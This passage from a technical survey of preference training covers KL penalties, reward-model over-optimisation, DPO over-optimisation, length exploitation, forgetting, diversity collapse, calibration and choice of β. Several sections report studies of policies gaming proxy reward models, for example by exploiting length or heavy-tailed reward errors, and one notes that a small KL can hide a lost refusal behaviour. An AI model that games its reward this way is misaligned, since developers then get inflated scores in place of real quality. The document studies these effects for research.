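Other methods can do better than any setting of β. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept β for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. Larger values kept the KL lower, but the highest gold score came from SignCert-PO, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

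The choice of reference model can also change the outcome. The earlier comparison of reference resets with a smaller β left open whether lowering β gradually would work as well as the resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this by dividing β by the current round number, which in theory should match the resets. The gradual schedule beat a fixed β but not the resets, perhaps because each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well.

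### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL penalty may give no protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³. It then overrates one response in a million by more than 100. If the policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.08 nats. Rarer errors require even less divergence. The reward model overrates one response in a trillion by more than 10,000, and producing such responses 0.01% of the time also raises the average by at least 1, with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If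 rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require at least 0.5 nats.

In the second case, 99.99% of the responses are no better or worse than before training. A developer who looked only at the proxy reward and the KL would see a large improvement and almost no drift. No positive β prevents this, because the normalising constant Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and that average is infinite at every positive β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

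Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

They then checked two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The Pythia model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

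These reward models are therefore probably not vulnerable in this way, although no search can cover all possible text, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not cause the fall seen in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depend on quality, because text that exploits a reward model tends to be bad. If so, over-optimisation is an ordinary consequence of how reward models generalise and does not require extreme errors.

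Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. That works when very high scores are meaningless, but it would distort a task such as share trading, where rare large gains and losses are real.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies also get worse with too much training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured this on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. Every run made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

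With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data, then declined while the KL kept growing. That is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was rising for the first 150. With 256 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared across many runs. It also appeared in Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with DPO and SLiC.

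Performance declined less with IPO than with the other two losses. IPO kept the policy at a lower KL for the same β, as its finite target would suggest, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all. Larger models also declined less. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones and began to decline almost immediately. This differs from Gao's finding that the policy's size hardly affects the peak. In DPO, however, the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

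Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The measurements therefore support a rise and a fall, but can't show which formula is right.

### Preference accuracy and quality

Developers can easily measure how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen response first on held-out pairs, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that this accuracy barely predicted win rates. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rates no better.

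*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a likely reason: the DPO loss does not register probability that moves to worse responses outside the data.

Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select the best available model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on an agent that handles customer requests. One of them overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Checking whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference model was a better guide to which version to keep than the margin or the accuracy.

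That last finding seems to conflict with the summarisation results, where win rates improved at first while chosen responses became less likely. The difference may be due to the tasks. A post has many good summaries, so a policy can move from one to another without harm, but a customer's request may have only one correct sequence of actions.

### Length

Length is the best-documented feature that preference training exploits. People and model judges often prefer longer answers. Park and colleagues showed that DPO models write increasingly long responses as training continues, even after their win rates stop improving.

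Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of what a policy learns is a preference for length. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled responses to new prompts and regressed each response's log-ratio linearly on its length. Length explained much more of the variation in log-ratio for the 1B model than for the two larger models.

Length also explained more when the KL budget was small, at every model size. The team hypothesises that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest pattern in the labels first. A strong KL penalty may therefore reduce the total change in the policy while increasing the share of that change due to length.

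Training the 2.8B model with a correction for length improved its win rates in comparisons that accounted for length, but the model still over-optimised, possibly more than before. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO exploits.

### Overfitting the labels and exploiting the score

In the summarisation runs, quality often began to fall before the model had seen any pair twice, so it could not have been memorising repeated examples. A drift towards unseen responses is a more likely cause of this over-optimisation.

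Repeating the data can cause a further decline. Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for several passes. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply for all three. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that DPO got worse when trained on a full dataset instead of 100,000 examples. The paper suggests overfitting to the training prompts as a possible reason but does not test this.

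Reward models reacted differently to repetition in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The team trained proxies on small datasets and measured the loss on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693:

| Training data | Passes | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Training the proxy reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the optimised policy's gold score, while training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Other experiments at OpenAI reportedly contradicted the finding that larger models need as many comparisons as smaller ones, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

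A reward model trained on too few comparisons is inaccurate, and developers can detect this with held-out pairs before they train a policy with it. Exploitation is harder to detect because a reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still fail on the responses that a policy later produces. Developers can find these errors by labelling new responses from the trained policy, then update the reward model to correct them.

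Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much retraining the reward model would help. If developers split a total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model each time, the final gold score rises by β′d log k, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Retraining reduces the part of the loss due to unfamiliar responses, but not the part due to random noise.

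*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured over-optimisation across four rounds of RLHF. The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a Pythia policy with 410 million and even smaller proxy reward models. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the answers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though a small amount remained after the fourth. Most methods gained little after the third round.

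The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often did not recover from early over-optimisation. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so almost all of the improvement came from the new labels.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

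If more comparisons make a reward model more reliable, a policy trained on them should be able to move further from its reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. They assume that the rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses would suit any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

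σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This combines two limits. The first, σ√(2K), is the square-root law from the start of this section, and it would apply even if every reward were known exactly. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of the 2pM suitable responses, and the largest of N normal rewards averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

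With σ = 1 and, purely for illustration, p = 0.01, the bound gives these values:

| Comparisons | KL at which the data become the limit (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons does not quite double the largest possible gain. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the upper bound, and that this factor approaches √2 for large budgets. The upper bound is the same when raters make errors according to the Bradley-Terry model.

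The practical advice is to let the KL budget K grow in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget, developers give up improvement that the data could support, and with a larger one they risk over-optimisation. Only the first claim follows from the theory. The proofs assume an ideal reward model, which scores each response by its expected reward given the labels. Maximising this score never lowers the true reward on average, so in the theory a larger K does not help but does no harm. The harm comes from errors in real reward models, which the bound does not account for.

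To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained for a single pass. For 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses each and used the proxies either to select the best of N or to reweight the responses by the formula for π*. They recorded the highest gold score at any N or β, then fitted four functions of M to ten proxies of each kind. This table shows the share of variation that each function explained with reweighting:

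| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence that growth follows √(log M) rather than log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit almost equally well, and log M fit slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels and the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √(log M) is almost linear in log M over such a short range.

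The experiment selected or reweighted stored responses without training a policy or using human labels, and it tested best-of-N only up to 8 nats. Since PPO needs much more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, developers can't use the numbers in the table above as budgets for reinforcement learning. They also have no direct way to measure p. They can still use the finding that the improvement available from preference data grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

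### Evidence from human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) replaced the gold model with human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests, they treated one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the others' scores as the truth. They then gave more weight to the texts that the proxy scored highly and measured how the average human rating changed.

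For small changes, the derived gain in true quality is A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. When B is negative, this is Gao's best-of-n curve. A is √2σρ, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and ρ is the correlation between proxy and true quality. A perfect proxy therefore reaches the limit of σ√(2K), and a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 gains half as much. B depends on the true quality of texts with extreme proxy scores, which the correlation alone does not determine.

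Estimates of both A and B from 30% of the texts predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than estimates of A alone. This result, based on human ratings, confirms that the curve can start to bend early, but it only covers KL up to 0.1 nats, far below the level at which gold scores fell in the other studies.

Choi and colleagues also ran DPO three times and scored the results with a reward model. The policies gained about half as much reward as ideal reweighting would have at the same KL. Some of the movement away from the reference model therefore did not increase the reward.

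## What the tuned model keeps and loses

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model can have lost very different things. Researchers have compared the skills, response diversity and calibration of models before and after preference training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

### Benchmark losses in InstructGPT

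Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with PPO made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tasks, a decline they call an alignment tax. To reduce it, they combined PPO's gradient in each update with 27.8 times the gradient for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data. They used eight pretraining examples for every response to a customer's prompt.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and RTE tests whether it can tell if a statement follows from a passage.

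| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The mix recovered most of the losses, and labellers liked the responses about as much as before. It helped less when the prompts contained no solved examples. On such prompts, PPO lowered GPT-3's DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mix raised it only to 15.2. An SFT model scored 15.8 on the same test, so imitation training alone can cause a loss of this size.

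The team also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of the mix. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty in this test kept the policy near the original GPT-3 rather than the SFT model, so the failure was not due to a reference model that had already lost the skills.

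The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, which came from customers. Among the customer prompts that the team categorised, 46% asked for open-ended writing and under 3% asked questions about a supplied text, as SQuADv2 and DROP do. Pretraining data covers a much wider range of text. But even with pretraining data mixed in, scores on both benchmarks fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when the team doubled the length of training.

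### Forgetting in later experiments

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the fall in the average benchmark score from the reference model to the tuned policy. Gains on some benchmarks can offset losses on others in this average. In the InstructGPT table, for example, PPO gained almost 10 points on RTE but lost almost 18 on SQuADv2.

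Recent measurements suggest that DPO can cause little forgetting by this definition. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) taught a model new facts through continued pretraining and then trained it on preference pairs. Its average score on six benchmarks fell by 7.1 points, 6.3 from the continued pretraining and 0.8 from the preference stage. Half the data in the preference stage was general preference pairs, which probably helped to preserve older skills, though the paper does not measure how much.

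Some apparent losses of knowledge are changes in how the model answers. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO and two related methods lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions that test common sense. Some of the tuned models' responses gave the content of an option instead of selecting one, and others contained "Sorry, I don't know." Such a model is less useful for the task but may still have the knowledge needed to answer.

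Preferences learned earlier can also fade when developers run DPO several times with different goals. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that, across four preference settings, later rounds weakened some earlier preferences, left others stable and strengthened a few. The effect depended on how the goals were related and the order of training.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether the KL divergence from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and then tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO runs rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept their older skills almost intact, while those trained with SFT lost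 a substantial part.

Language models are expensive to train to completion, so the study looked for the cause of forgetting in a small image classifier. The classifier first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. It then trained on the digits alone, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The study measured forgetting by how much worse the classifier became at recognising clothing. The forward KL, which averages over the starting model's outputs, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

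The forward KL probably predicts forgetting slightly better than the reverse KL, which RLHF uses, because it is more sensitive to behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

The relationship is weaker in language models. A curve fitted to the Qwen results explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the forward KL and the drop on other tasks, across all its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The paper estimated each KL from 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the difference, but some of its models with a larger KL had a smaller drop on other tasks.

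Further experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm. For the image classifier, they worked out which correct labels would minimise the KL. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself at preserving older skills.

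Training on the model's own responses tends to keep the KL low. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. A policy that gives only those correct answers, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL of log 4, or 1.4 nats, and no always-correct policy has a lower one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to this closest policy. If SFT trained the model to always give one answer whose log-probability under the starting model was −40, the KL could reach 40 nats.

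The theorem does not apply to a reward model that scores some good answers higher than others. With such a reward model and no penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring answer and could be far from the starting model.

The team also tested SimPO, a method similar to DPO but with no reference model. Its loss is

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) − 1)

On the science questions, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers did about as well as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers did not explain why older skills were protected. SimPO's chosen responses came from the SFT data and its rejected ones from another model. The test shows that a log-odds loss on such pairs does not prevent forgetting, but not how much DPO's reference model would have helped.

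*CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on responses from a different model, aya-3B. This caused no catastrophic forgetting, but scores improved by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Training on EuroLLM's own responses worked considerably better.

### Diversity of responses

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of each post differed in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF made the summaries much less varied in wording and meaning, but did not clearly change how often they contradicted one another.

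Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The reward model alone can't explain this, because using it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries kept the variety across posts about the same or increased it.

RLHF performed better than SFT overall, including on news articles, which it had not been trained on. It helps a user who wants one good summary but may be worse for someone who wants many different ideas.

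Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that larger values, which strengthen the KL penalty, reduced diversity and generally made the summaries worse. This does not follow from the formula for the best policy. A large enough β makes the SFT model itself the best policy, so one might expect a stronger penalty to preserve more of that model's diversity. Training probably failed to reach the optimum in the runs with larger β, though the experiment does not show why.

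Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed diversity through each stage of training for Olmo 3 7B. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the pretrained model without SFT or DPO. The researchers generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much their meanings differed. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity:

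| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The models had lost much of their diversity before preference training began. The SFT model usually serves as the reference, so a KL penalty would keep the policy near a model that was already much less varied than the pretrained one. DPO removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left.

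RL-Zero kept nearly all of the pretrained model's diversity, even though the reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. This is partly because RL-Zero changed less than the final Think and Instruct models did. On creative writing, a judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the pretrained model's only about half the time, but chose the Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97% of the time.

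Those two models' stories were more alike in meaning than the pretrained model's, even though their wording was more varied. The number of distinct stories among 16 samples, with similar stories counted as partial duplicates, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Lost diversity can include varied wrong answers, which are not worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses. On IFEval, the test of instruction-following, 83% of the diversity loss remained, compared with only 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Most of the loss on MBPP therefore came from eliminating wrong answers.

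### Why the best policy can be concentrated

Even if training reaches the best policy exactly, that policy may give nearly all its probability to one response. The penalised objective divides reward gaps by β before adding them to the reference model's log-odds. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability. The best policy gives the preferred response these probabilities:

| β | 52.5% of raters prefer it (gap of 0.1) | 73% of raters prefer it (gap of 1) |
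|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | almost exactly 100% |

At β = 0.01, a difference that raters can barely detect makes the policy give the same response almost every time. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.01 makes one response 22,000 times as likely as the other. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that loss of diversity is a normal consequence of the objective when β is small. They also show that replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL does not reliably solve the problem.

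*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives every response some probability. The mathematics is right, but that probability can be too small to matter. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy at β = 0.1 gave B a probability of 0.0001, so a user would see it about once in 10,000 samples.

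*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to remove the pressure towards a single response by dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. This favours outcomes in proportion to their rewards, rather than only the best one. Developers could then use the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference model without also relying on it to preserve variety.

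### Calibration

Pretraining encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may undo this.

Preference tuning can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 70%, which matches how often A is right on questions like this one. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is 0.41. The best policy adds this gap divided by β to the reference model's log-odds, so at β = 0.1 the log-odds of A rise from 0.85 to 4.9, a probability of 99.3%.

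The policy gives the right answer about 70% of the time, compared with 58% for answers sampled from the reference model. However, the policy's probabilities are no longer a good guide to whether its answers are right.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument about DPO. DPO's loss depends on how probabilities change relative to the reference model, so it does not reward the policy for keeping them accurate. The paper also claims that DPO necessarily makes the policy overconfident in the chosen responses. This claim is too strong, because likelihood displacement often lowers the probability of those responses.

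InstructGPT's bias tests provide a before-and-after comparison of confidence. In Winogender, the model chooses between two versions of a sentence that differ in a pronoun, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". In CrowS-Pairs, the sentences differ in the social group they mention. Ouyang and colleagues measured the entropy of each choice, which is 1 bit when the model gives both versions equal probability and 0 when it is certain. The 175-billion-parameter models had these averages:

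| Model | Winogender | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.735 | 0.410 |
| SFT | 0.503 | 0.241 |
| PPO | 0.618 | 0.326 |
| PPO with pretraining mix | 0.737 | 0.413 |

An entropy of 0.735 bits corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21%, and 0.618 bits to about 85% to 15%. PPO therefore made the model more certain, and the pretraining mix restored GPT-3's uncertainty almost exactly. But when the prompt asked for a respectful sentence, the model trained with the mix had an entropy of 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 0.362 for GPT-3.

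The SFT model was even more certain than the PPO model, so preference training isn't the only stage that increases confidence. The PPO runs started from a different SFT model, which had trained for fewer passes and with some pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show that PPO made the model less certain. The tests have no correct answers, so they measure the models' confidence but not whether it is justified.

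Tuning can make a model's wording more cautious while making its probabilities more extreme. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

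### Changes that KL hardly registers

A model's behaviour can change greatly even when the KL divergence is small, partly because training measures the KL as an average over prompts. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous. The reference model refuses it 99% of the time, the tuned policy complies 99% of the time, and the two are otherwise identical. The KL is 4.5 nats on the dangerous prompt but only 0.0045 nats on average. If the training set contained no such prompts, the measured KL would be zero.

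Harmless changes can have a much larger KL than the loss of refusals. If a new writing style adds an average of 0.05 nats per token, it contributes 20 nats over a 400-token response. The change from refusing to complying contributes only 4.5 nats, however long the response is, if the policy continues as the reference model would once it has begun to comply. KL regularisation would therefore penalise the new style more than the loss of refusals.

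The change also doesn't need to affect most responses to a prompt. A policy that raises the probability of a harmful response from 0.1% to 5% makes it 50 times as common, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Someone who tried the prompt ten times would have a 60% chance of never seeing that response.

Training can also change how the model responds to prompts unlike those in the training set, sometimes for the better. About 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but the model learned to follow some instructions in other languages. In one example, it followed a Swedish request for a story about a time-travelling frog but wrote it mostly in English. A KL measured on the training prompts would barely reflect either the new ability or the switch to English.

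These examples are consistent with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues. The KL on the training task can predict average losses across broad benchmarks because a large shift in one area often disturbs others. It is a much weaker predictor of changes in a single behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, so developers have to test that behaviour directly.

### Faults of the reference model

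Staying near the reference model also preserves behaviour that developers would like to remove. InstructGPT's pretraining mix restored lost skills, but it also made the model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the models gave truthful answers this often:

| Model and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, questions only | 31% | 55% | 30% |
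| 175B, questions only | 28% | 76% | 71% |
| 175B, with an instruction to admit uncertainty | 44% | 94% | 61% |

The mix cancelled all of the smallest model's improvement. The large model kept most of its improvement on the plain questions but lost much of it when the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Such replies count as truthful, so some of the decline could come from the model giving fewer of them. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also fell, from 59% to 32%.

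Social biases can persist as well. *RLHF Deciphered* describes earlier work in which RLHF made a model's statements about all the groups tested more positive but left the differences between groups similar to those in the original model. Raters who compare single responses may never notice such differences.

The best policy also keeps the reference model's preferences between responses with equal reward. If the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 9% and another 1%, the best policy makes the first nine times as likely as the second at every β. Lowering β makes both solutions more likely relative to wrong answers but does not change the ratio between the two.

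*P²-DPO* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, argues that DPO cannot teach a response that the reference model would never produce. Language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the concern is still reasonable in practice, because a policy that generates its own training data will rarely produce a response that the reference model almost never gives.

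GX-Chen and colleagues correct the imbalance between good responses by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good response that is common under the reference model and raises the rewards of rarer good ones so that the best policy makes them all equally likely. For the two correct solutions above, this means adding β log 9 to the rarer one's reward, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. In tests on language models and models that design molecules, MARA increased diversity without lowering quality. But if the reward model gave a rare bad response too high a reward, MARA would make that response more common too.

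## Choosing β, the reference model and the stopping point

How far preference training moves a model depends on β, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the reference model. These settings interact, so values that work for one model or dataset can fail on another.

### Typical values of β

Many developers start with β = 0.1, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for most tasks. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, recommends the same starting value. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range.

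Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried smaller values. They trained SFT versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and Tülu 2, on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
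| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | unusable text |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than 0.1, but halving them could undo much of the gain. The benchmark has 804 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about one percentage point, and the smaller differences between win rates could be due to chance.

At small β, a few tokens changed in probability far more than the rest. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and it lost more as β fell, so responses became longer. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent this, because the token appears only once in each response.

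Unreliable labels may call for a larger β. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a model on pairs that the model had judged itself. It reports that the model solved 5.1% of problems at the first attempt with β = 0.1 and 13.6% with β = 5, though SFT still did better. The paper cites Tülu 3 as another case that needed strong regularisation, but Tülu 3 used a different loss, in which a β of 5 is not strong.

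### Length normalisation

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The margin now depends on the average change per token, which is much smaller than the total change, so β has to be larger to produce a similar margin. If both responses have the same length, a normalised β of 5 is equivalent to these values in the ordinary loss:

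| Tokens in each response | Equivalent β in ordinary DPO | Shift in log-odds for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| 200 | 0.025 | 40 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 200 nats |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |

For responses longer than 50 tokens, the length-normalised loss with β = 5 holds the policy less tightly to the reference model than ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. In ordinary DPO, a β of 5 would give a margin of 1 after a shift of only 0.2 nats.

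If the two responses differ in length, no single β makes the length-normalised and unnormalised losses equivalent. With normalisation, a one-nat change in the log-probability of a 100-token chosen response affects the margin four times as much as the same change for a 400-token rejected response. Normalisation also changes the best policy. If the policy fits the rewards exactly, a response's log-ratio is |y| · (r − c)/β, where |y| is its length in tokens, r is its reward and c is the same for all responses to the prompt. If two responses have the same reward and one is twice as long, the longer one's log-probability therefore moves twice as far from its reference value.

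Without length normalisation, long responses can dominate the margin just because they contain more tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only the last improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

### Learning rate and training time

With one-sided labels, DPO has no finite optimum, so the KL distance depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, as well as on β. Lambert describes β as setting this distance, because training moves towards the exact solution for that β. That description would be correct if training reached a finite optimum.

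β itself affects the speed of training, because the DPO gradient is multiplied by it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by plain gradient descent, with the same learning rate for every β. The policy ended 0.54 nats per token from the reference model at β = 0.01 and 0.83 nats at β = 0.002. At β = 0.0005 it hardly moved, although the usual account of β predicts the largest change there.

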